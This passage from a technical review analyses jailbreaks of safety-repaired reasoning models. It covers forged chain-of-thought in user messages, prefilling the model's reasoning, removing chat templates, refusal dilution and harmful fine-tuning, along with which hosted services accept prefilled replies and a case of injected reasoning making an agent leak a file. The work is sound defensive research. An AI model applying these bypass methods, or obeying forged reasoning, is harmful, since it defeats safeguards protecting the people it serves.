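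Struppek and colleagues usually inserted their text at the start of the model's reasoning. The R1 models then tended to write harmful material in the chain of thought and refuse in the answer. The researchers counted these responses as successful attacks because the reasoning often contained organised instructions or working code.

### Imitating reasoning in the user's message

*H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) exploits services that display a model's reasoning. The attacker controls only the prompt and uses it to feed an altered version of that reasoning back to the model. (The name stands for "Hijacking Chain-of-Thought", but the method differs from Zhao and colleagues' puzzle attack.) The group tested it on extremely dangerous requests disguised as teaching material. OpenAI's o1 at first refused about 98% of them, but fewer than 2% under the attack.

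*Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey since updated to include this attack, wrongly applies the fall in refusal rate from 98% to below 2% to a group of models that includes DeepSeek-R1. Kuo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 gave out criminal strategies "without any additional tricks", so its refusal rate had little room to fall. For R1 and its descendants, the result shows at most that the attack would be unnecessary before a repair.

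An attacker can imitate a model's reasoning without copying any of it. In CoT Forgery, an attack described in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a language model invents a justification for each harmful request in the style of the target's reasoning, and the attacker puts it in the user's message. The attacker controls only that message and makes a single attempt.

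They tested six OpenAI models on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. The bare requests succeeded 0% to 4% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to more than 80% on o4-mini and the two open gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models. The average across all six was about 60%. OpenAI does not show users the full reasoning of o4-mini or GPT-5, so hiding the chain of thought does not prevent attackers from imitating it.

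In one further experiment, deliberately absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the models were not weighing the argument. In another, a different model rewrote the forged text to keep its argument but remove the target's characteristic style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models recognise their own reasoning by how it sounds, regardless of the markers around it. The rewriting may have changed the text in other ways too, but style is the most likely cause of such a large drop.

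This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that reasoning at the end of the user's message added only a few points. Both groups tested gpt-oss-120b, which resisted such text almost completely on three of the five lists in Li and colleagues' tests. But Li and colleagues used the same short passage for every target model, while Ye and colleagues wrote a full justification in the target's own style. Position matters a great deal for a short, generic text placed at the end of the user's message, but a good imitation of the target's reasoning can apparently work even there.

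Li and colleagues' mathematical argument for the importance of position assumes that a model's attention (the mechanism by which it weighs earlier text) falls almost entirely on the last few tokens. Special markers always follow the user's message, so under this assumption nothing an attacker writes in that message could have much influence. The success of CoT Forgery on gpt-oss suggests that the assumption is too strong.

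Ye and colleagues did not test any R1 model. STAR-1's training examples contain no forged reasoning, which is a reason to expect models trained on them to be vulnerable to it. However, as scored by Llama Guard and similar judges, these models failed on ordinary jailbreak prompts at rates well below those CoT Forgery reached on o4-mini. It is unknown whether that resistance would carry over to good imitations of R1's reasoning, but testing this on a 7B model would take little compute.

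### The test with 150 forged openings

*AdvChain* provides the most direct evidence on repaired R1 models. It took harmful requests that the unrepaired 7B model had refused, along with the chain of thought behind each refusal. A stronger model then rewrote each chain so that it still began safely but turned towards compliance partway through. This produced 150 requests, each with a forged opening for the reasoning. The model under test had to finish the reasoning from that opening and write an answer, and Llama Guard 3 judged only the answer.

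The table compares the results with the same models' attack success rates on two lists of direct requests. All figures are percentages except the counts, which are calculated from the percentages. The last column gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals for the forged openings.

| 7B model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Forged openings | Successes out of 150 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 51.0 | 45.1 | 74.67 | 112 | 67.2–81.0 |
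| UnsafeChain | 26.0 | 27.0 | 60.67 | 91 | 52.7–68.1 |
| STAR-1 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 54.67 | 82 | 46.7–62.4 |
| SafeChain | 38.0 | 38.0 | 44.00 | 66 | 36.3–52.0 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 14.67 | 22 | 9.9–21.2 |
| AdvChain | 4.5 | 2.0 | 9.33 | 14 | 5.6–15.1 |

STAR-1 training cut successful attacks by about 85% for direct requests and by about a quarter for forged openings. On a third list of direct requests, the plain harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, the STAR-1 model failed 11.67% of the time, still far below 54.67%.

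The effect of the forged openings is probably larger than the gap between 6% or 8% and 54.67%. Even the unrepaired model had refused each of the 150 requests at least once, so the STAR-1 model would very likely refuse nearly all of them if nobody interfered with its reasoning. With the forged openings, the unrepaired model complied with three quarters of them.

This result differs greatly from that of Brůna and colleagues, who found that planted reasoning alone did nothing. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is much larger and more recent than the distilled 7B model and refused every bare request. The planted texts also differed. The AdvChain group rewrote reasoning that the 7B model had produced, so most of each opening probably sounded like the model's own. Brůna and colleagues had an old, uncensored model write theirs and ended it with a sentence meant to discourage further reasoning.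 Ye and colleagues' experiment on style suggests that this difference could matter, but confirming it would require testing the same model with both kinds of text.

When the attacker wrote the start of the reasoning, SafeChain's model did better than STAR-1's, although it failed four to six times as often on direct requests. Its lead of 16 responses could be chance, but STAR-1's large lead on direct requests still disappeared, which is a reason not to rank repairs by those scores.

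### Fixed openings and an attack called adaptive

The paper's "Adaptive CoT Hijacking Attack" is a static test by the usual definition. The group built the openings from one model's refusals and gave them to every other model unchanged, with one attempt per request. An attacker with control of the output could revise openings that failed or write new ones for models that resisted, so the figures are best read as minimum success rates for someone with that access.

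Results from Struppek and colleagues suggest that a model can resist a whole collection of ready-made openings and still be vulnerable to one written for it. When they tried 115 ready-made openings in the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, at least one worked on only 25% of requests. They then wrote an opening that matched how the model usually reasons about borderline requests, which raised success to 92.2% without extensive tuning. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored opening succeeded on 54.8% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the best ready-made style.

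The comparison also favours the group's own model. AdvChain's training data consists mostly of chains of thought in which a stronger model inserted a turn towards compliance and then a correction. The test openings contain the same kind of turn, inserted in much the same way, but stop before any correction. The test therefore resembles AdvChain's training data, whereas the other repaired models were not trained on anything like it. The AdvChain model's 9.33% shows that it learned to recover from this kind of turn, but is much weaker evidence that it can recover from other kinds of forged reasoning.

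RealSafe-R1's training examples contain no deliberate wrong turns, yet it failed on only 14.67% of the forged openings. That is eight more failed responses than AdvChain, a gap well within sampling error, so a model can get a low failure rate on this test without deliberate practice at recovering. However, RealSafe-R1 also refuses two thirds of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 18.0% for AdvChain. The group did not try forged openings on harmless requests, which would show whether either model was recovering from a bad turn or refusing whenever the reasoning mentioned danger.

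The nine-response gap between STAR-1 and UnsafeChain and the 16-response gap between STAR-1 and SafeChain are also not statistically clear. The gap between the two best models and the rest is far too large to be chance, and so is STAR-1's improvement over the unrepaired model. All the models faced the same requests, so comparing their results request by request could detect smaller differences, but this can't be done from the published totals.

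Judging only the final answer probably makes all the models look safer than they are, since it misses the kind of harm Struppek and colleagues found in the reasoning of R1 models. Keyword matching found a refusal in 74.00% of the AdvChain model's responses and Llama Guard 3 flagged 9.33%, so at least one response in six was neither identified as a refusal nor flagged. Some of those may be safe answers that steer the user elsewhere, and others may be harmful answers that Llama Guard 3 missed, as it missed six of 19 in the SafeKey group's small sample.

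### A different model and longer openings

The group ran the same 150 openings on versions of Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model that Alibaba trained itself. It did not have a RealSafe-R1 version to compare. These are the attack success rates in percent:

| Safety training | Distilled R1 7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.67 | 30.00 |
| UnsafeChain | 60.67 | 39.33 |
| SafeChain | 44.00 | 14.00 |
| STAR-1 | 54.67 | 12.67 |
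| AdvChain | 9.33 | 8.67 |

On Qwen3-4B, AdvChain's lead over STAR-1 shrinks from 45 points to four. That is a difference of six responses, which could easily be chance. The same 1,000 STAR-1 examples seem to protect one model quite well and the other poorly.

Part of the reason is that Qwen3-4B was safer before any repair, failing on 9.5% of StrongREJECT requests compared with 45.1% for the distilled 7B model. But the openings came from the 7B model's reasoning, and Qwen3-4B may have been less likely to continue reasoning unlike its own. If so, openings built from Qwen3-4B's refusals would succeed more often, and the low figures in the last column would partly reflect an attack poorly matched to the model. The published results do not separate these explanations.

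*Self-ReSET* (2026) varies the length of the planted text, which the AdvChain test does not. The paper starts from reasoning that had actually become unsafe and cuts it to different lengths, apparently counted in tokens. The model under test then continues from there. The two distilled R1 models each have a version trained to recover from its own unsafe reasoning. These are attack success rates in percent, converted from the paper's safety scores:

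| Model | First 50 tokens | First 250 | All the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired 7B | 86.3 | 88.5 | 91.6 |
| Trained 7B | 25.2 | 45.0 | 60.3 |
| Unrepaired 8B | 82.1 | 89.4 | 87.0 |
| Trained 8B | 17.9 | 23.6 | 36.6 |

For the unrepaired models, 50 tokens of unsafe reasoning were nearly as effective as the whole chain. The trained models found it harder to recover as the unsafe reasoning got longer, and the 7B model's failure rate more than doubled between the shortest and longest lengths. A repair can therefore look much stronger or weaker depending on the length tested. Every score in the paper corresponds to 131 prompts for the 7B family and 123 for the 8B family. This suggests the researchers took the unsafe reasoning from the unrepaired model and reused it on the trained versions, which would make this a fixed set too.

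### Downloaded models and hosted services

Anyone who downloads a repaired model can prefill its output. This takes only a few lines of code, which is less work than fine-tuning the refusals away, and it doesn't change the weights.

Struppek and colleagues compared prefilling three models with using versions whose refusals other people had removed. The modified versions gave harmful help on 78.2%, 91.6% and 98.3% of requests, about the same rates as prefilling the originals with all 115 openings. On quality, a judge preferred the prefilled answers for gpt-oss-120b in 86.9% of comparisons, but preferred the modified versions' answers for the two Qwen3-Next models in more than 85%.

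Skipping the reasoning can also make the model less capable. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b scored between 10 and 54 points lower with almost every style of opening when it did no reasoning of its own. This loss matters little to an attacker whose request mainly calls for facts.

Brůna and colleagues compared how much of a model's response users could write on the main hosted services. OpenAI's interfaces ignored any reply that a user tried to begin. Google no longer let users begin a reply through its main interface for Gemini 3, but still did through a second interface meant for programs written for OpenAI's service. DeepSeek let users write both the reasoning and the start of the answer. Anthropic let users begin the answer for Claude Haiku 4.5 and has since stopped doing so for some newer models. The researchers reported the weakness to the affected companies in May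 2026.

Li and colleagues also attacked hosted models with planted reasoning. On AdvBench, attack success rose from 1.7% to 59.6% for DeepSeek V3.2 through its prefilling feature, and from 1.5% to 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. It stayed at 0.2% for GPT-5.2, but if OpenAI's interface discards the planted text, that figure doesn't measure the model's resistance to the attack. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, attack success rose only from 1.9% to 3.5% through an interface that accepted a prefilled reply, so the low rate reflects the model itself.

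A school or company that hosts a repaired R1 model decides how much of the model's reasoning users can write, often without knowing it. The software that serves open models commonly has one interface that takes the user's message and adds the markers itself, and another that continues any text it receives. Li and colleagues used the second interface to attack open models and regard it as a serious vulnerability. If an operator exposes that interface, or lets users edit the model's earlier reasoning, a model repaired with STAR-1 could be as weak as it was in the test that produced the 54.67% figure, or weaker against someone who adapts the openings.

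Users who can send only messages cannot prefill the model's output, so the AdvChain figures do not apply to them directly. They can still imitate the model's reasoning in their messages, and stripping out the reasoning markers would probably not stop this attack, because much of its effect came from style.

The risk grows if the model also reads web pages or files, because someone other than the user can then supply the forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested this with a program that had access to a secret file and was asked to summarise a page. Hidden instructions to upload the file succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on five of the six models and 26% on the other. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

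## Why the restored refusal gives way

A repaired model may fail to detect that a request is harmful, so nothing triggers a refusal. Or it may detect the harm and comply anyway. Training the model on more kinds of harmful requests can help only with the first failure.

Some experiments on this question show only correlations. Others change one part of the prompt, the reasoning or the network to see whether the refusals change. Most of them did not use repaired R1 models, so their conclusions apply to those models only by analogy.

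### The first few tokens of an ordinary chat model

The idea of shallow alignment comes from work on chat models that answer without reasoning first. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the assistant versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base versions, which had no safety training. On 330 harmful instructions, the Llama assistant began 96.1% of its responses with one of two stock refusal phrases.

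The group then started the base models' responses with the opening words of a refusal and let the models continue. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the Llama base model, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Base models have already learned from ordinary writing that text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. Safety training can therefore produce good test scores by changing little more than the opening words of a response.

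To see whether it had done so, the group measured how far the assistant's predictions differed from the base model's at each position k of a harmful answer y to a request x:

D(k) = Σᵥ p_A(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) · log [p_A(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / p_B(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)].

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the assistant and the base model give to a next token v. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the assistant continued it much as the base model would. The group confirmed this by supplying more and more tokens of a harmful answer, which raised the assistants' rate of harmful responses from near zero to over 50%.

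Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example responses don't naturally write ones that start to comply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful opening that a reward could penalise. STAR-1's examples contain only flawless reasoning, so they also lack responses that start to comply and then refuse.

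A distilled R1 model begins with its reasoning, though, so its first few tokens contain no refusal. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to harmful requests from the unrepaired 7B and 8B models. The vast majority opened with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", including responses that ended in a refusal. For these models, asking what the refusal depends on is more useful than asking how many tokens the safety training changed. Possible factors include the markers around the prompt and the opening and length of the reasoning.

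### When the model does not register the harm

A chat template is the set of markers that a program puts around each message to show where the user's text ends and the model's reply begins. Liu and colleagues removed the template from harmful prompts and left the requests unchanged. They did this with unrepaired models and with versions that they had repaired by plain supervised fine-tuning. These are the safety rates in percent, with and then without the template:

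| Model | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B, unrepaired | 35.1 → 34.5 | 45.2 → 49.2 | 58.9 → 51.9 |
| Distilled 7B, repaired | 99.0 → 77.7 | 84.8 → 77.6 | 86.8 → 76.8 |
| Distilled 14B, unrepaired | 50.5 → 63.6 | 57.2 → 60.4 | 75.1 → 62.7 |
| Distilled 14B, repaired | 99.8 → 96.9 | 92.0 → 85.2 | 94.3 → 81.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, unrepaired | 93.0 → 65.2 | 62.8 → 58.0 | 56.5 → 47.8 |
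| Qwen3-4B, repaired | 99.4 → 82.1 | 94.0 → 88.4 | 91.1 → 66.5 |

The intervention lowered the repaired R1 7B model's StrongREJECT score from 99.04% to 77.74%. The percentages fit a test of 939 prompts, so the fall amounts to 200 more unsafe responses. The unrepaired model's score moved by less than one point on the same prompts. Some of the refusals that the repair added must therefore have been a response to the markers rather than to the request. The training objective allows this, since every harmful training request came inside the same markers and led to a refusal.

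The other results in the table make the finding less general. The repaired 14B model lost only 2.9 points on StrongREJECT. It lost 13.0 points on WildChat, but the unrepaired 14B model lost nearly as much (12.4), so the repair can't be the reason. Qwen3-4B lost 27.8 points on StrongREJECT before any repair and 17.3 points after it, so a model can depend on its template without being trained on a small safety dataset. Even the 7B model kept most of the safety it gained from the repair. Without the template, it was still more than twice as safe on StrongREJECT as the unrepaired model.

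A user in a chat window can't remove the template, because the operator's program adds it. Anyone who has the weights, or access to an interface that continues raw text, can remove it.

Liu and colleagues believe the models also react to alarming words instead of the intent behind them. They identified the words that most affected each refusal, had GPT-4o write harmless questions containing those words, and added the questions to the training data. For the 7B model, over-refusal fell from 48.7% to 28.0%, but the safety rate on WildJailbreak also fell, from 84.8% to 76.0%. When they chose the words at random, over-refusal fell less, to 35.3%, and the safety rate fell further, to 62.8%. The first result suggests that some of the model's resistance to jailbreaks had been a reaction to vocabulary, but the experiment only weakly supports this explanation, because adding harmless examples of any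 kind may simply make a model more willing to answer.

A model could also recognize the harm at first and lose track of it later. Zhao and colleagues propose that this effect, refusal dilution, is why their puzzle attack works. They studied it in Qwen3-14B, not in any repaired R1 model.

A language model processes text in successive stages called layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful and over harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a refusal direction. When they removed it from the model's internal activity, attack success on a list of harmful requests rose from 11% to 91%. When they added it, the model complied with 1% of harmless instructions instead of 94%. The direction clearly affects refusal, and its strength at any point is

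R = h · v,

where h is the activity at the last token of the input and v is the refusal direction, scaled to length one.

They then placed the same puzzle before every request and cut the model's puzzle reasoning to six lengths, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning grew, R fell in the later layers for harmful requests but barely changed for harmless ones. The model's attention to the words of the harmful request also fell relative to its attention to the words of the puzzle. R declined similarly in GPT-OSS-20B.

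The researchers set the length of the reasoning, so longer reasoning does weaken the signal in this set-up. It is less clear that it does so by drawing attention away from the request. To test this, they switched off some of the attention heads (the units that carry out attention) whose focus on the request had declined most. This lowered R more than switching off the same number of random heads, so these heads support the refusal signal. But a long chain of thought could also weaken the signal in some other way, and the test measured only the signal, not how often the model complied.

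### When the model registers the harm and complies anyway

Yang and colleagues argue that the unrepaired distilled models often detect that a request is harmful but don't refuse it. They compared each distilled model with an ordinary assistant from the same model family, such as the 8B model with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B assistant. They located the 200 attention heads that contribute most to refusal in the ordinary assistants and used them to derive a refusal direction for each layer. Pushing the distilled 7B model along these directions lowered its attack success rate on JBB-Behaviors from 59% to 27%, and pushing it the opposite way raised the rate to 87%.

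While the models read a harmful prompt, the refusal signal in the distilled models stayed fairly close to the signal in the assistants. At the first token that the models generated, it dropped sharply. The gap between the two models widened by 189% of the signal's average size for the 8B model, 100% for the 14B and 20% for the 7B. These are only measurements, but the group also intervened at exactly that token. It forced the reasoning to begin with a safety-related word or phrase, or added the refusal direction at that position only. The attack success rates on StrongREJECT, in percent, were:

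| Start of the reasoning | Distilled 7B | Distilled 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own first token | 49.2 | 37.4 |
| One word ("Safety") | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| An eight-token phrase about safety | 24.6 | 10.5 |
| Refusal direction added at the first token | 15.0 | 7.4 |

One word at the start of the reasoning removed more than half of the harmful responses, so the first token is an effective place to intervene. But this does not show that the drop in the refusal signal makes the models comply. The 8B model's signal also dropped on harmless prompts, and words like "Okay" pushed out words like "Sorry" in the last layers whether the response ended in a refusal or in harmful help. A drop that occurs in both cases cannot explain why one response refuses and another complies. The size of the drop also does not track how unsafe the models are, since the 7B model had by far the smallest drop but gave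 more harmful responses than the 8B. The refusal signal is also indirect evidence that a model had recognised harm.

In a side experiment, the group trained a single artificial token to sit at the start of the reasoning and added it to both unrepaired models and models trained on STAR-1. In the unrepaired 8B model, the token cut attack success on StrongREJECT from 37.3% to 2.2%, but GCG attacks still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 62.0%. It changed little in the STAR-1 models, where attack success on WildJailbreak went from 15.1% to 12.0% for the 7B and from 7.8% to 8.2% for the 8B.

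STAR-1 training had apparently already fixed most of what a better first token can fix, so the remaining failures on jailbreak prompts probably have another cause. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks act earlier, by changing the model's internal assessment of whether a request is harmful. The model would then be failing to recognize harmful requests, but they did not test this idea.

*AdvChain* examines a repaired R1 model directly and locates the problem later in the reasoning. The researchers gave harmful WildJailbreak prompts to the 7B model before and after STAR-1 training, split each chain of thought into steps, and had GPT-4o score every step from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). They kept only the chains whose first steps scored 2 or lower and whose final answer was judged harmful by Llama Guard 3. In these chains, the early steps often averaged below 1.5 and the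 last steps often scored above 4. The paper calls this growth of small deviations a snowball effect.

The experiment is observational, and the group selected only chains that start safe and end harmful, so harmfulness had to rise somewhere in between. The smooth rise in the average does not show that individual chains drift gradually, because the average would look just as smooth if every chain jumped from safe to harmful in one step, but at different points. The unrepaired model's chains followed the same pattern, so the repair did not create it.

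A low score at the start is also ambiguous. The group describes these early steps as the beginning of a legitimate analysis, but a step that merely restates the user's question would also score low, and a model that missed the harm in a well-disguised prompt would begin the same way. The scores are therefore consistent with both failures, and telling them apart would require checking whether the early steps mention the danger.

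The group found the opposite shift on harmless WildJailbreak prompts. In chains that started out helpful but ended in a needless refusal, helpfulness scores began above 4.5 out of 5 and often fell below 2 in the second half. The same selection problem applies, because these chains were chosen for how they started and ended.

The group's intervention with forged openings is the better evidence that STAR-1 models can't recover, but it does not show how often the model turns towards compliance on its own.

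Ye and colleagues offer a different reason a model might continue from harmful reasoning, based on how it distinguishes its own text from other people's. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles (system, user, reasoning, answer and tool output), then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

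The researchers then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. On the reasoning passages, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that the text was reasoning. This fell only to 83% when they removed all the markers. When they put the whole conversation inside the user's markers, it was still 85%, and the probability that the text came from the user was only 2%. The model represents text that sounds like reasoning in almost the same way as text marked as reasoning.

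The probe's measure of role confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make a model leak a file through hidden instructions, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but the group also tested the explanation by rewriting forged reasoning so that it no longer sounded like the target model, and the forged reasoning lost most of its effect. Both results support the explanation for the OpenAI models, but not yet for R1 models, repaired or not.

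Role confusion is one of the failures in which the model complies despite the harm. The forged text probably supplies a conclusion that the model treats as already reached, rather than persuading it that the request is harmless, since absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. If so, a STAR-1 model could have learned to judge requests well and still skip that judgment when the preceding text appears to contain one.

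This result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that markers matter a great deal, because the two groups removed markers to answer different questions. A model can rely on style to tell who wrote a passage and still have learned to refuse mainly when the usual markers surround the prompt. A model with both habits would be more vulnerable, because an attacker could exploit either one.

### Where in the response the outcome is settled

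The explanations disagree most about when it is decided whether the model refuses. A later drift in the reasoning can cause the refusal to fail only if the first token or sentence has not already settled this; otherwise, the drift is only a symptom.

Yamaguchi and colleagues, who showed how much opening sentences can matter, also tracked the outcome through the whole chain of thought. They cut each chain after each sentence in turn and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. If all ten responses have the same outcome, the text up to the cut has determined it. In the unrepaired distilled 8B model, the outcomes became consistent early in the chain, often after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, this happened more gradually. The test intervened on the text, but it covered only 32 prompts per model, drawn from those where different chains had led to different outcomes.

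*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) puts the decisive point even earlier. The study tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. A probe that read the model's internal activity at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, scoring 0.84 to 0.95 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second probe that saw only the first word did little better than chance, so the information lies in the model's activity and not in the text.

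The probe is correlational, so the researchers also intervened. They cut each chain of thought after 20% of its length, sampled eight final answers from the cut, and computed the spread

4q(1 − q),

where q is the share of refusals among the eight. The spread is 1 for an even split and 0 when all eight agree. It was below 0.2 on average for every model, and it shrank further with longer cuts. Switching the reasoning off entirely changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts. In none of the four models did reasoning reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal.

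Ri and colleagues conclude that the reasoning mostly completes an outcome that is already set. Their measure of spread does not quite prove this, because it only records whether answers from the same cut agree with each other. It would miss a case where all eight answers at 20% were refusals and all eight at 100% were compliant, as happens when a chain starts safe and ends harmful.

The researchers also looked for swings, where the text of a chain moved from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance or back. Between 15% and 34% of the chains contained one. The researchers sampled 100 answers from before and after each swing and found that between 71% and 92% of the swings, depending on the model, made no significant difference to the outcome.

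This is a problem for the snowball explanation. If most changes of direction in the text have no effect, the rising scores in *AdvChain* could come from chains whose outcome was settled before the scores began to rise. Neither paper alone is enough to settle this, because *AdvChain* scored a repaired R1 model without intervening, and the other paper intervened on models that are neither distilled from R1 nor, in this experiment, repaired.

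Repaired models may differ. When Ri and colleagues trained their four models with STAR-1 and with SafeKey, the probe's score at the first token fell by 0.11 on average. The reasoning contained fewer swings, but about as many that changed the outcome. Repair with outside examples therefore seems to weaken the link between the opening and the result, which would leave more room for the reasoning to go wrong later. The group's other explanation for weak safety reasoning still holds, because the repair did not make the models deliberate more. Running the same test on a repaired distilled model, with 100 answers sampled before and after each turn, would show whether drift is a cause in that model.

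Thousands of tokens of reasoning could make a model less likely to refuse if they come before a refusal has taken shape, but have no such effect afterward. This would explain why refusal dilution and the early-decision findings seem to conflict. Ri and colleagues forced their models to reason past their natural stopping point and saw no change, but those models faced ordinary requests, and most had probably dealt with the question of harm by the time the extra reasoning began. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the model reasoned through a puzzle first and had to judge the harmful request afterward.

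The studies of distilled models at least agree that the beginning of the reasoning matters. Yamaguchi and colleagues changed the outcome substantially by altering the first sentence, and Yang and colleagues did so by altering the first token. STAR-1 probably works partly by changing this beginning, which would explain why its models refuse plain requests so reliably and why attackers gain so much by writing the beginning themselves. Measuring D(k) between a distilled model and its repaired version along a harmful chain of thought would test this directly.

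### Whether further fine-tuning undoes the repair

Someone with the weights can also train a model to comply with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B assistant on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured its attack success rate after every second weight update. The rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The predictions for the first few tokens changed most. The group argues that this explains why the attack is so quick, since an attacker has little to reverse if safety training changed mainly those predictions.

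In *The Dark Deep Side of DeepSeek*, Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025) similarly fine-tuned the distilled 8B model with LoRA on 240 harmful examples. Its attack success rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 2% to 96%. The same training raised the rate from 8% to 78% for Mistral-7B, an ordinary chat model.

The distilled model in this experiment had never been repaired, so the result doesn't show the loss of a repair. The 96% is more informative than the size of the increase, because the starting figure of 2% is hard to reconcile with the tests by Wang and colleagues, in which the same unrepaired model responded unsafely to 41% of StrongREJECT requests. Xu and colleagues used different requests, judged the responses by hand and dropped those in which the model had misunderstood the question. They also observed that the model's reasoning sometimes exposed harmful details before a refusal, and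 they apparently counted such responses as safe.

After the attack, the model rarely considered safety in its reasoning, and when it did, later steps overrode the concern. The fine-tuning therefore changed the content of the reasoning, not just its opening words. This goes beyond the effect that Qi and colleagues measured in a model without reasoning.

A repaired model would probably lose its refusals about as easily as Llama-2's assistant version, which lost most of its refusals in six updates despite a much more extensive safety process. STAR-1 installs its refusals with 40 weight updates, and supervised fine-tuning does nothing to protect earlier training from later training. But neither the STAR-1 group nor the group that tested Llama-2 attacked a repaired R1 model, so the number of examples needed is a guess. It might also depend on the size of the repair dataset.

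Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. After Ri and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on STAR-1's safety examples, it complied with 71.7% of harmful requests, up from 26.5%, and refused 14.8% of harmless ones, down from 44.9%. The same examples made the other three models safer. Qwen3-8B, for example, complied with 41.0% of harmful requests, down from 86.9%. OpenAI had already given GPT-OSS its own safety training, which the new examples seem to have displaced. The examples contain R1's reasoning, which may have conflicted with how GPT-OSS had learned to reason about its rules, but the study does not establish the cause.

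A school or company that fine-tunes a repaired R1 model on its own documents runs the same kind of risk. Its training data will usually contain no refusals, so safety scores from before fine-tuning are a poor guide to the safety of the fine-tuned model. The school or company would have to repeat the safety tests each time it retrains the model.

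## Training methods that aim at deeper robustness

Repairs like STAR-1 train a model on reasoning that is sound from start to finish, so it gets no practice at recovering from bad reasoning. It may also learn to refuse because of markers or alarming words. Several groups have since designed training methods to address these weaknesses. Each has been tested on distilled R1 models, but few of the tests use an adaptive attacker.

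### AdvChain: rehearsing a wrong turn and its correction

AdvChain trains the model to recover when its reasoning goes wrong. A stronger teacher model made the 1,000 training examples by rewriting STAR-1's data. According to the paper, 800 examples contain reasoning that starts to go along with a harmful request and then corrects itself. In the other 200, the reasoning starts to refuse a harmless request and then corrects itself.

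The construction has four stages. As an illustration, take the STAR-1 request from a user who wants to find some witnesses in order to threaten them:

1. The request needs a sound chain of thought that ends in refusal. The teacher can write one, but the group reused STAR-1's, in which the reasoning establishes that the harassment policy applies.
2. The teacher chooses a point in this chain where the reasoning could plausibly go wrong. There it inserts a passage that makes excuses for the request and starts to consider how to fulfil it.
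3. The teacher writes a second passage that identifies the danger in the first, rejects the excuse and returns to refusing.
4. The pieces go together in order: the original chain up to the chosen point, the wrong turn, the correction, and the rest of the original chain. The teacher can smooth the joins. The final answer is still a refusal.

The 200 examples of needless caution go through the same stages, starting from STAR-1's harmless requests and their helpful answers.

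Training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning for five epochs in batches of 128, or about 40 weight updates. If s is the sound opening, w the wrong turn, v the correction, m the rest of the chain and a the answer, the loss for a request x is

L = −log p(s | x) − log p(w | x, s) − log p(v | x, s, w) − log p(m, a | x, s, w, v).

STAR-1's training lacks the third term, which rewards the model for correcting itself after a bad passage. The second term is less desirable because it rewards the model for writing the bad passage. A trainer could leave w out of the loss, but the published objective covers the whole chain.

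AdvChain's training examples could matter to operators who display a model's reasoning. When a language model scored each step of the examples for harm, the scores rose in the middle and then fell. A model that imitates the examples closely might show users some of those middle steps. AdvChain's safety tests would not detect this, because Llama Guard 3 judged only the final answers.

On a mixture of known jailbreak methods, attacks on the 7B model succeeded 45.4% of the time before any repair, 28.1% after STAR-1 training and 9.3% after AdvChain. The AdvChain model was also the most resistant in the group's test with 150 forged openings, although that test resembles its training data. It refused 18.0% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 16.8% for the unrepaired model, and its scores on two mathematics tests and one coding test stayed within two points of the unrepaired model's.

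It is unclear how much the rehearsed hesitation contributes to the low over-refusal. The STAR-1 model in this comparison, which refused 42.0% of the XSTest questions, was trained only on harmful requests. Zhang, Loye and colleagues had already greatly reduced over-refusal by adding 100 ordinary harmless questions to their training data. The AdvChain group varied the ratio of its two kinds of example and found that more needless-caution examples led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts, but it did not test the same number of harmless examples without the hesitation.

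### RECAP: reinforcement learning from a flawed start

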